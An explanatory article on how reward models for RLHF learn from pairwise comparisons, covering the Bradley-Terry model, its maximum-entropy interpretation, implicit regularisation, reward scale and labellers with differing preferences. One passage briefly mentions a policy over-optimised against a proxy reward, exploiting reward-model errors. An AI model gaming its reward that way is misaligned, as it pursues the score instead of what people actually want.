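# Implicit regularisation in pairwise preference learning for reward models

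## What does a reward model learn from pairwise comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, representing how much people would like that response. Developers of language models train reward models as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its responses earn a high reward. RLHF is now one of several techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training on text, and it remains the main one for matching people's preferences.

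The human data usually consist of comparisons, in which a labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn these marks into rewards, developers combine the Bradley-Terry model, which converts rewards into probabilities of preference, with the logistic loss, which measures how badly those probabilities fit the marks. The Bradley-Terry model also gives the most uncertain predictions compatible with certain totals in the data. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this observation to papers by Henery in 1986 and Joe in 1988. The observation suggests that training on comparisons tends to produce rewards that imply no stronger preferences than the comparisons support, even without a term in the loss for this purpose. The question is whether trained reward models show this tendency, and in what sense.

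### From a labelled pair to a gradient step

Suppose a labeller prefers response A to response B. The Bradley-Terry model treats this as a chance event whose probability depends on the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, so if A wins three times as often as it loses, the gap is log 3, or about 1.1.

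Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley–Terry model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The model makes a strong assumption. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, which the model determines with only n − 1 free parameters. For nine responses to one prompt, 8 parameters determine 36 probabilities. The model cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

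Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a single comparison, this means minimising the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. The slope of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − σ(z)), where 1 − σ(z) is the probability the model gave to the opposite label. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step against the slope, so it raises the preferred reward and lowers the other by the same amount. These changes are larger when the model gave the observed label a low probability.

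Suppose the preferred response has a reward of 0.2 and the other has 0.7, both rewards can be adjusted directly, and the step size is 0.5. The gap is −0.5, so the model gives the observed label a probability of 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. The slope of the loss with respect to each reward has size 0.62. One step therefore raises the first reward by 0.31 to 0.51 and lowers the second by the same amount to 0.39. The gap is now 0.12, the probability 0.53 and the loss 0.63. A second step on the same pair would be smaller, since the slope has shrunk to 0.47. The slope keeps shrinking as the gap grows, to about 0.007 at a gap of 5, but it never reaches zero.

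The gap z between two responses' rewards settles at a finite value only if labellers disagree. If three labellers out of four choose A, the upward and downward steps balance where σ(z) = 0.75, at a gap of log 3. If all four choose A, every step is upward and the gap keeps growing.

In practice, a reward model computes all rewards with one network. A gradient step on a single comparison moves the network's parameters in the direction (1 − σ(z)) × (gradient of the preferred reward − gradient of the other reward), where z is the preferred reward minus the other reward. Because all responses share these parameters, the step also shifts the rewards of responses that no labeller saw.

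### Only reward gaps count

Adding 10 to both rewards in the worked example leaves the gap, the probability, the loss and the step unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions give the same preference probabilities and lead to the same best policy in the later stage of RLHF.

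So the comparisons do not determine whether a reward of 4 on one prompt is better than a reward of 2 on another. Developers fix the free constant by convention. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes shifting the rewards so that responses written by labellers have an average reward of zero. A single reward also has no probabilistic meaning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Converting it into a calibrated confidence, one that matches how often the model is right, requires a separate step.

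Doubling every reward keeps the responses in the same order but doubles the gaps between them, so a predicted preference probability of 0.73 becomes 0.88. The reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it orders correctly, does not change. Two models with identical accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how confident their predictions are.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a distribution. It is minus the sum of p log p over the possible outcomes, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A comparison with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The entropy falls to 0.56 at 0.75 and 0.25, and to 0.06 at 0.99 and 0.01.

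A distribution is maximally uncommitted if it has the highest entropy of all distributions that meet the stated constraints. Suppose there are three options, and the only constraint is that the first has probability 0.5. Giving the other two 0.25 each produces an entropy of 1.04. Giving them 0.4 and 0.1 produces an entropy of 0.94, and favours the second option over the third without evidence. Which distribution is maximally uncommitted depends on the constraints.

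The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p. It is the sum of p log(p/q), which is zero only when the two are equal and is not symmetric in p and q. Suppose four people choose between two options and split three to one, so that p is 0.75 and 0.25. A prediction of 0.5 for each option has a divergence of 0.13 from these labels. A prediction of 0.99 for the favourite has a divergence of 0.60, more than four times as much, even though it ranks the options correctly and the 0.5 prediction doesn't rank them.

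The average logistic loss on a pair equals the entropy of the labels plus the KL divergence of the prediction from the labels. Training cannot change the entropy, so minimising the loss means minimising the divergence. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) also states this equivalence. In the example, the lowest possible loss is 0.56, at a prediction of 0.75.

Minimising the divergence between label frequencies and predicted probabilities protects against overconfidence when a pair's labels are split. But a pair judged only once has label frequencies of 1 and 0. Those labels have zero entropy, so the divergence is minus the log of the probability predicted for the preferred response, and it keeps falling as that probability approaches 1. Any limit on the model's confidence about that pair has to come from other comparisons that involve similar responses, from a penalty, or from the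 way training runs.

### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Regularisation is anything that steers training towards some solutions over others that fit the data about as well. Explicit regularisation adds a term to the loss. With a single comparison that always goes the same way, the logistic loss has no minimum, because widening the gap z between the two rewards always lowers it slightly. Adding a penalty of 0.01z² gives the loss a minimum at a gap of about 2.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94. In neural networks the penalty is more often on the size of the parameters, but Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, notes that networks seem to generalise well even without an explicit penalty.

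Implicit regularisation produces a preference of this kind without adding a term to the loss. The textbook case is a linear equation with too many unknowns, such as w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, where training must find w₁ and w₂ using squared error as the loss. Infinitely many pairs fit perfectly, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) can only move along the direction (1, 2), so it arrives at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) derives the general result for starts at zero. From another starting point, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to that point, so if it starts at (5, 0) it stays there.

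Rewards are an even clearer example. In the worked update above, the step raised one reward by exactly as much as it lowered the other, so their sum stayed at 0.9, and further steps would not change it. The loss is the same for every value of the sum, so gradient descent keeps the initial one. The sum's value is harmless because only gaps between rewards matter, but the example shows that a training procedure can determine something the data do not. As *Compressive Sensing* (2026) argues for modern networks in general, when zero loss does not single out one solution, an explanation of the result has to include the algorithm and the initialisation.

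### Why overconfident rewards are a practical concern

In the last step of RLHF, the language model is trained as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a system that chooses actions. Training raises the policy's average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy, which is the model at the start of this step. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

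The scale of the rewards matters because the objective weighs them against the penalty. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. If a reward model's differences between responses are twice as large as they should be, the penalty is therefore effectively half as strong. Accuracy on held-out comparisons does not reveal this error, because it depends only on which response gets the higher reward.

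The rate at which labellers agree gives an estimate of how large the reward gaps should be. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. If two labellers decide independently, each with probability p of choosing the more popular response, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72.6 per cent then corresponds to a p of about 0.84 and a reward gap of about 1.6. The estimate is rough because it treats every pair as equally contested, and some pairs are surely close to unanimous. Still, a reward model that predicted 0.99 on most pairs would be a poor match for labellers like these.

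*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), citing earlier work, describes this drift as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, in which the predicted probabilities converge to 1. It calls the failure over-optimisation, a word Lambert uses for a problem at a later stage, when the policy is trained too hard against a reward that is only a proxy for what people want. The two problems are distinct, since a policy can exploit errors in a reward model whose confidence is reasonable, but inflated reward gaps make the policy problem worse.

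### What could be uncommitted, and what could make it so

"Uncommitted" can describe a reward model's predictions for the comparisons in the data. If labellers split three to one, giving the majority's choice a probability of 0.75 is uncommitted in this sense, but giving it 0.99 is not.

A reward model can match its data exactly and still be quite confident about pairs that nobody compared. Suppose A beats B three times in four, B beats C three times in four, and no labeller has compared A with C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is log 3 for each compared pair, so the gap between A and C is 2 log 3, and the model predicts that A wins with probability 0.9. Someone who knew only the two results and did not assume that a single number per response explains them could reasonably choose a probability closer to 0.5.

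A policy can also be called uncommitted if it spreads its probability over many responses. The spread depends on β and the reference policy as well as on the rewards. With a small enough β, even modest gaps in reward produce a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time.

Any such caution could come from the loss, the model class or the optimiser. Under the logistic loss, a unanimous comparison keeps widening the reward gap, whereas squared error with a target gap of 1 would pull the gap to 1 and hold it there. The second possible cause is the model class. The 0.9 for A against C comes from the assumption of one reward per response, and a network that computes rewards from features of the text adds assumptions about which responses are alike. Vardi reports that a plain linear predictor and a diagonal linear network can end at different solutions under the same loss and training procedure.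 Both compute linear functions, but the diagonal network builds each weight as a product of several parameters. The third possible cause is the optimiser, including its starting point, its step size and when it is stopped.

In reward models, the link to entropy comes from the Bradley-Terry model and its loss, so it holds for any optimiser that reaches the minimum. When the labels are unanimous and the rewards can fit them all, there is no minimum, and the size of the reward gaps depends on how the optimiser moves and when it stops. Much of the literature attributes implicit regularisation to the optimiser alone, which is too narrow for reward models. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026), for instance, defines it as the idea that algorithms behave as though an explicit regulariser were present.

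## In what sense is a Bradley-Terry fit a maximum-entropy solution?

A Bradley-Terry fit has the highest total entropy of any set of predictions that gives every response as many expected wins as it had in the data. This holds whenever the logistic loss has a minimum, and follows from an identity about the function log(1 + e^z). The entropy is summed over all comparisons, so the result guarantees little about any single prediction.

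### The identity for one comparison

Let p be a candidate probability that response A beats response B, and let H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) be the entropy of the comparison. For any number z,

log(1 + e^z) = max over p of [pz + H(p)]

The first term in the bracket, pz, grows as p moves towards 1 when z is positive and towards 0 when z is negative. The second, H(p), grows as p moves towards 0.5. The derivative of pz is z and the derivative of H(p) is −log(p / (1 − p)), so the slope is zero where log(p / (1 − p)) = z, which gives p = σ(z). This is the only maximum because H(p) is strictly concave. At that point log p = z − log(1 + e^z) and log(1 − p) = −log(1 + e^z). Substituting these into the entropy gives H(p) = log(1 + e^z) − pz, so the maximum value of pz + H(p) is log(1 + e^z).

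When z = 1, a probability of 0.5 makes the bracket 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193, and a probability of 0.9 makes it 0.9 + 0.325 = 1.225. The sigmoid's value, 0.731, makes it 0.731 + 0.582 = 1.313, which is log(1 + e). The functions log(1 + e^z) and −H(p) are called convex duals because a maximisation of this form turns each into the other.

Any other p falls short of the maximum by the KL divergence KL(p ‖ σ(z)). With z = 1 and p = 0.5, the shortfall is 0.120.

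### From one comparison to a data set

Suppose labellers compared responses i and j m_ij times and preferred i in c_ij of them. Let z be the reward gap r_i − r_j. Each win for i costs log(1 + e^(−z)), which equals log(1 + e^z) − z, and each win for j costs log(1 + e^z). The pair's loss is therefore m_ij log(1 + e^z) − c_ij z. Replacing log(1 + e^z) by the maximum above, summing over pairs and collecting the terms that contain each reward gives

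total loss = max over p of [Σ over pairs of m_ij H(p_ij) + Σ over responses of r_i × (expected wins of i − observed wins of i)]

The expected wins of i are the sum of m_ij p_ij over its opponents j.

Training minimises this quantity over the rewards. Suppose some choice of probabilities gives a response more expected wins than it had. Lowering that response's reward without limit then drives the bracket to minus infinity. If the response has too few expected wins, raising its reward does the same. The only probabilities that survive the minimisation are those that satisfy the win-total constraint for every response, and for them the second sum vanishes. The maximisation and the minimisation can change places because the bracket is concave in the probabilities and linear in the rewards, and because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. So

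lowest total logistic loss = highest summed entropy under the win-total constraints

The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers of this problem. Each constraint has a multiplier, which gives the rate at which the optimum changes as that constraint moves. Shifting a small fraction of a win from B to A therefore lowers the highest attainable entropy at a rate equal to the reward gap, r(A) − r(B), in nats per win.

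Gradient descent on separate rewards leads to the same condition. The derivative of the total loss with respect to r_i is the expected wins of i minus its observed wins, so the updates stop when the two are equal.

Joe (1988) apparently reached this result in *Majorization, Entropy and Paired Comparisons* without knowing of Henery's earlier paper. Hamilton and colleagues consider Joe's presentation the more complete. They call the win-total constraint the retrodictive criterion because it requires the model to "predict" results already observed.

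The Bradley-Terry model can meet these constraints in nearly every case. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, consider a tournament in which each pair meets once and the results follow any probability distribution, including one with correlated results. Building on Joe's work, they prove that a Bradley-Terry model can match, or come arbitrarily close to, any set of expected win totals that such a tournament can have. It can only approach extreme totals, such as those where one group of responses always beats the rest. The fitted rewards are finite only if, however the responses are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Separable data fail this condition.

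### Jaynes's rationale and Luce's doubt

The usual reason for maximising entropy comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. When someone knows only a few averages, many probability distributions fit them. Jaynes argued in 1957 that the one with the highest entropy is the least biased choice, because choosing any other would mean assuming information that the person does not have. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* recounts how he used this idea to reinterpret statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles, as a form of statistical inference.

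If an analyst of preference data knows only how many comparisons each response won, the Bradley-Terry probabilities add the least to that knowledge. But the developer of a reward model also knows which response won each comparison, and the win totals discard most of that record. Jaynes's argument concerns missing information, but here the information is available and the model does not use it.

Using only the win totals makes sense if they contain everything the data can reveal about the rewards, in which case statisticians call them a sufficient statistic. Hamilton and colleagues reproduce a proof, due to Bühlmann and Huber in 1963, that this assumption implies the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the data include a win for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A. Reversing all three results leaves every win total unchanged. If only the totals matter, the likelihood must also stay the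 same, which requires the log-odds of the three results to sum to zero. This is the Bradley-Terry condition. The entropy argument therefore doesn't give the model independent support, because accepting the win totals as a complete summary already implies Bradley-Terry.

The constraint also counts lucky wins as merit. Hamilton and colleagues quote a defence of it, which is roughly that the results alone give no grounds for claiming a team should have won more games than it did. They reply that this overlooks the bias that can come from a finite number of observations. The problem is severe for reward models because a response may appear in only one comparison. If each response has its own free reward, the constraint then requires the model to predict the outcome of that comparison with certainty.

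Hamilton and colleagues report that Luce, a mathematical psychologist, doubted in 1959 that the principle of maximum entropy applied to choice at all. One reason for doubt is that the principle describes what an observer should believe, whereas a labeller's choices have their own causes and may be less random than the win totals allow. Luce nevertheless derived the same formula from the behavioural axiom that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Experiments can contradict that axiom, but because maximum entropy is a recommendation about how to reason from win totals, they can show only that its predictions are poor.

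### Three responses and thirty comparisons

Suppose labellers compare three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt, with ten comparisons per pair. A beats B 8 times, A beats C 7 times and B beats C 6 times. A therefore has 15 wins, B has 8 and C has 7.

Let x be the fitted probability that A beats B. A must have 15 expected wins from 20 comparisons, so its probability of beating C must be 1.5 − x. B must have 8, so its probability of beating C must be x − 0.2. These probabilities also give C the correct total, so the constraints leave x undetermined. The Bradley-Terry model also requires log-odds to add along a chain, so the log-odds of x and of x − 0.2 must sum to the log-odds of 1.5 − x. The solution is x = 0.736.

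| Comparison | Observed share | Fitted probability | Entropy of observed share | Entropy of fit | KL divergence of fit from observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 0.736 | 0.5004 | 0.5768 | 0.0111 |
| A over C | 0.7 | 0.764 | 0.6109 | 0.5468 | 0.0106 |
| B over C | 0.6 | 0.536 | 0.6730 | 0.6905 | 0.0082 |
| Sum | | | 1.7843 | 1.8142 | 0.0299 |

(The last digit of a sum can differ from its column because of rounding.)

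With their average set to zero, the rewards are 0.73 for A, −0.29 for B and −0.44 for C. The expected wins are 10 × (0.736 + 0.764) = 15 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C, as required. Summed entropy rises from 1.784 to 1.814. Multiplying 1.814 by the ten comparisons per pair gives 18.14, which is also the minimum total logistic loss.

The prediction for A against C moves the other way. A won 70 per cent of those comparisons, but the model predicts 76.4 per cent, and the entropy of that pair falls from 0.611 to 0.547. A's odds against B were 4 to 1 and B's odds against C were 1.5 to 1, which together imply odds of 6 to 1 for A against C, or a probability of 0.857. The fitted value lies between this and the 0.7 from the direct comparisons. The maximum-entropy property allows this because the entropy gained on A against B outweighs the entropy lost on A against C. A prediction can therefore be more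 confident than the labels for that pair.

The sum also weights each pair by its number of comparisons, so the result depends on which pairs the developer sends to labellers. Suppose labellers had compared A with C 100 times and A had won 70, with the other results unchanged. The observed shares would be the same, but the fitted probabilities would be about 0.705 for A over B, 0.709 for A over C and 0.505 for B over C. With 100 comparisons, the fit for A over C now stays close to its observed share of 0.70, and B's apparent advantage over C almost disappears. A pair with no comparisons contributes nothing to the sum, so the maximum-entropy property does not apply to the model's prediction for that pair.

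### The rise in entropy equals the misfit

In the table, entropy rises by 0.0299 nats, and the KL divergences of the fit from the observed shares also sum to 0.0299. The two are always equal when the fit is finite. Recall that a pair's KL divergence is its average loss minus the entropy of its labels. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the total loss depends on the labels only through the win totals. The observed shares and the fitted probabilities have the same win totals, so replacing the first with the second leaves the total loss unchanged. With that replacement, the loss is the entropy of the fit. Hence

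summed KL divergence of the fit from the observed shares = summed entropy of the fit − summed entropy of the observed shares

where both sums weight each pair by its number of comparisons.

This argument works for any set of probabilities with the same win totals as the observed shares. Because a KL divergence is never negative, no such set can have a higher summed entropy than the fit. This gives a second proof of the maximum-entropy result, one that doesn't use Lagrange multipliers.

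The identity also measures how much of the information in the labels the fit discards. If every prediction were 0.5, the summed entropy would be 3 log 2, or 2.079. The entropy of the observed shares is 0.295 below that level, and the entropy of the fit is 0.265 below it. The fit therefore loses about a tenth of the observed reduction in entropy, because no assignment of one number per response can express that part.

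Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general result about this misfit. They start from the distribution that generates the comparisons and do not assume that true rewards exist. They show that the expected logistic loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs, of the KL divergence of the model's prediction from the true preference probability. The weights reflect how often each pair is compared. Training therefore finds the member of the Bradley-Terry family with the smallest average divergence from the true preferences, which makes it a KL projection.

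If the true preferences have the Bradley-Terry form and the model class contains them, the minimum recovers them for essentially every pair that the data cover. Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to collect data that guarantees this form, which is to draw the preferred and rejected responses independently from two separate sources. The correct reward for a response is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the preferred source to its probability under the rejected source. Suppose the preferred source produces A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3, and the rejected source produces A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.3. The rewards are log 3 for A and 0 for B, which imply that A beats B three times in four. This matches the data, because 0.6 × 0.3 is three times 0.3 × 0.2. A developer can meet the condition by independently sampling preferred responses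 from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model. Human labellers' preferences are not guaranteed to have the Bradley-Terry form, and a projection onto the wrong family can be far from the truth.

### What a neural reward model matches

A reward model that takes text as input has no separate parameter for each response, so its constraints are different. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a response's length and the number of lists it contains. The same derivation then gives one constraint per feature, requiring its expected total over the winning responses to equal its observed total. If length were the only feature, the model's expected word count for all the winning responses would match the observed count, and the model would otherwise be as uncertain as possible. The win-total constraints are the special case in which each response has its own feature.

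In a typical reward model, the last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the activations below it. At a minimum of the loss, its predictions therefore have the highest entropy among those that match the totals of these activations. But training also changes the activations to lower the loss, and the lowest loss for a given set of activations equals the highest entropy that matching their totals allows. So training the lower layers reduces the entropy that the last layer maximises. The entropy of the final predictions depends on how many features the network can learn and how closely they fit the labels.

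### Cycles and labellers with different tastes

In the three-response example, the fit removes a small circular component from the data by lowering the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 0.064 each. When the data are entirely circular, the fit predicts 0.5 for every pair. Suppose each pair is compared ten times, and A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. Each response wins 10 of its 20 comparisons, so these predictions satisfy all the constraints, and no others have higher entropy. The entropy rises from zero for the observed shares to 2.079 for the fit, which is the largest possible rise.

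Ten labellers who flipped coins and split five to five on each pair would produce the same predictions. The model's uncertainty is a sensible summary of the coin flips, but it is badly wrong for the cycle, where the next labeller's choice is entirely predictable for every pair. A prediction of 50% can therefore come from balanced evidence or from a model that cannot represent the evidence, and we cannot tell which from the prediction alone.

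Cycles can arise even if every labeller is consistent. If one labeller ranks the responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what reward models learn from such mixtures. It defines hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the model, such as the labeller's identity or instructions.

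Their main theorem shows that the learned rewards rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the others. A voting rule of the same name ranks candidates in an equivalent way. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs, a reward that can be set independently for each response, and a squared penalty on the rewards that ensures a minimum exists. Without the penalty, the win-total constraint gives the same order whenever the fit is finite. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, a response's expected wins rise with its reward, so matching the totals requires a higher reward for the response with more wins.

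Ranking responses by Borda count can contradict a majority preference. Suppose three labellers out of five rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other responses with probability 0.6, and B always beats C. The average number of wins is 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, so B gets the highest reward. The maximum-entropy fit gives A a probability of about 0.42 of beating B, although 60 per cent of the labellers prefer A, because B's unanimous wins over C count towards its total.

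Another problem arises when some labellers care more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80 per cent of the users have high incomes and slightly prefer other content, the grant information wins one comparison in five. The reward model fits this share exactly by scoring the grant information log 4, or about 1.4, below the other content, so its probabilities are perfectly calibrated to the labels. Yet the information may benefit the minority far more than it harms the majority, and comparisons do not record how much anyone cares. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone.

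The same work includes a test on artificial data in which each option is a number a between 0 and 1. An option's utility is a if a is below 0.8, and otherwise it is either 2a or zero, with equal chances. The average utility is therefore always a, but the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count. By that count, an option at 0.9 ranks equal to one at 0.4, because it loses the half of its comparisons in which its utility is zero, and the larger utility in the other half doesn't raise its count any further.

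Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on a public data set in which labellers judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested the models on pairs containing a safe response and a harmful one produced by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful response higher in 3.7 per cent of the pairs, compared with 52.4 per cent for the model trained on helpfulness alone and 25.1 per cent for the model trained on both. Their alternative method learns a distribution of utilities for each response, so it can distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that divides labellers. A single reward per response cannot represent this distinction, even if training limits the gaps between rewards. Scoring responses by the low end of the distribution reduced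 the rate to 13.4 per cent in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

### Other entropies give other models

The derivation used Shannon entropy, but it also works for other measures of uncertainty. Any smooth function of p that bends downwards and peaks at 0.5 can replace H(p), provided its slope is steep enough to keep the solution away from 0 and 1. Maximising its sum under the win-total constraints then makes each probability an S-shaped function of the reward gap. Joe showed that the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses the cumulative normal curve in place of the sigmoid, is also a maximum-entropy model. Aldous and Kolesnik give another case, in which replacing p log p, the term whose sum training minimises, with −log sin(πp) / (2π) gives the curve of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails.

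Two models can therefore both be "maximum-entropy" and still differ in how confident their predictions are. If both predict that A beats B with probability 0.95, doubling the reward gap in each raises the Bradley-Terry prediction to 0.997 but the Cauchy prediction only to 0.975. B's chance of winning is then about 1 in 360 under Bradley-Terry and 1 in 40 under the Cauchy model.

The choice of entropy matters much less for moderate preferences. On the three-response data, the fitted probability that A beats C is 0.764 with Shannon entropy, 0.760 with the Cauchy version and 0.767 with an entropy based on squared probabilities. All three are above the observed 0.7. This follows from a theorem of Joe's, which Aldous and Kolesnik restate for any sum of strictly convex functions of the probabilities, minimised under fixed win totals. The solution always has strong stochastic transitivity, which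 means that if A is favoured over B and B over C, then A is at least as likely to beat C as A is to beat B or B is to beat C. The observed shares violate this because A beat B more often than it beat C, so the fit has to raise A's probability of beating C.

In this example, strong transitivity and the win totals together confine the probability for A over C to between 0.75 and 0.80. Every entropy of this kind, not just Shannon's, would therefore produce the extra commitment on that pair. Arnold (2007), in *Majorization*, describes a related result of Joe's. Majorization compares how spread out two lists of numbers are without choosing a formula for the spread. In this sense, no set of probabilities with the same totals is less spread out than a strongly transitive one. Majorization therefore rules out no value between 0.75 and 0.80, and only the choice of an entropy selects 0.764.

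The choice of an entropy is also the choice of a loss. *Fenchel-Young losses* are a family that makes the link explicit. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) gives the general formula, in which Ω is a negative entropy, Ω* is its convex dual, θ is the list of scores and p is the distribution of the labels:

L(θ, p) = Ω(p) + Ω*(θ) − ⟨θ, p⟩

The last term is the sum of each score times its probability. If Ω is −H for a single comparison, Ω* is log(1 + e^z), and the loss is the shortfall from the start of this derivation, which is the KL divergence of the prediction from the labels. *Learning Classifiers with Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, 2018) uses the construction to unify the logistic loss with several others and to create new losses from less familiar entropies. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) also derives an entropy from a loss, defining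 it as the lowest expected loss that any prediction can achieve for given label probabilities. For a loss that counts wrong guesses, this entropy is one minus the largest label probability.

Shannon entropy has one advantage over the alternatives. *Sparse Continuous Distributions and Fenchel-Young Losses* (2021) notes that minimising its cross-entropy loss is the same as maximising the likelihood. With the other S-shaped curves, such as Thurstone-Mosteller's, a maximum-likelihood fit generally does not reproduce the win totals. Hamilton and colleagues, again following Joe, derive the sigmoid from the requirement that a maximum-likelihood fit match the win totals. This is a better reason for choosing Shannon entropy than a general appeal to caution, but it still depends on accepting the win totals as the right constraint.

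The choice of entropy can substantially change how training behaves. For example, the entropy based on squared probabilities gives the sparsemax loss. For two responses with a reward gap z, the predicted probability is (1 + z)/2 when z is between −1 and 1, and exactly 0 or 1 outside that range. When all the labellers agree, the loss reaches zero at a gap of 1 and stops pushing the rewards apart. The rewards stay small, but the predicted probability reaches 1, which a model trained with the logistic loss only approaches.

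## What does gradient descent do when every comparison can be fitted?

When some reward in the model class orders every training comparison correctly, the logistic loss has no minimum, and gradient descent keeps widening the reward gaps. The predicted probabilities of the observed preferences approach 1. The parameters keep growing in size, but their direction converges, so training still selects among the many rewards that fit the data. This implicit regularisation affects the relative sizes of the gaps but doesn't limit how large they become.

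### Each feature adds a constraint

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w. For comparison i, let x_i be the list of the preferred response's features minus the other response's features. The reward gap is w · x_i, the sum of each weight times the matching difference. Let a_i = 1 − σ(w · x_i) be the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. The slope of the total loss is zero when

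Σ a_i x_i = 0

This is the earlier constraint on feature totals, with one equation per feature. A finite fit maximises the summed entropy Σ H(a_i) subject to this constraint.

Suppose there are three comparisons. The preferred response is 200 words longer than the other in the first, 100 words longer in the second and 100 words shorter in the third. It has one more list in the first, one fewer in the second and the same number in the third. In the third comparison only, the preferred response contains a worked example and the other does not. With length in hundreds of words, adding the features one at a time gives these fits:

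| Features in the model | Constraint added | Probabilities of the three observed labels | Summed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 2.08 |
| Length | 2a₁ + a₂ − a₃ = 0 | 0.82, 0.68, 0.32 | 1.73 |
| Length and lists | a₁ − a₂ = 0 | 0.77, 0.77, 0.31 | 1.70 |
| Length, lists and worked example | a₃ = 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

With all three features, the only solution is a₁ = a₂ = a₃ = 0. This is therefore the maximum-entropy solution, but no finite weights produce a probability of exactly 1.

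By Gordan's theorem, either some weights give every comparison a positive gap, or some non-negative values of a_i, not all zero, satisfy Σ a_i x_i = 0, but not both. The data are therefore separable exactly when their feature totals force every observed label to have probability 1.

A large network can easily fit every comparison. A linear reward can fit any set of labels if the difference vectors x_i are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as comparisons. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open language model, has 4,096 activations, so a linear reward on top of it could fit up to 4,096 such comparisons, even if the labels were random. Training the lower layers as well raises the number much further. Two labellers who disagree about the same pair would prevent a perfect fit, because no weights make both w · x and −w · x positive. A data set with one label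 per pair contains no such disagreements, even if people would disagree about many of the pairs.

### Ford's condition for a finite fit

If every response has its own free reward, the fitted rewards are finite only if, for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan (2000) credit this condition to Ford, who proved in 1957 that it is both necessary and sufficient.

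*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this in terms of a graph, with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. The fit is finite if and only if a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that a set of comparisons can link all the responses and still lack a finite fit, and that Ford's condition can be checked only once the results are in.

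Butler and Whelan also work out the fitted probability for each pair when the condition fails. If paths lead both ways between responses i and j, the fitted probability that i beats j lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a path leads only from i to j, the probability is 1. If no path leads either way, any value fits the data equally well.

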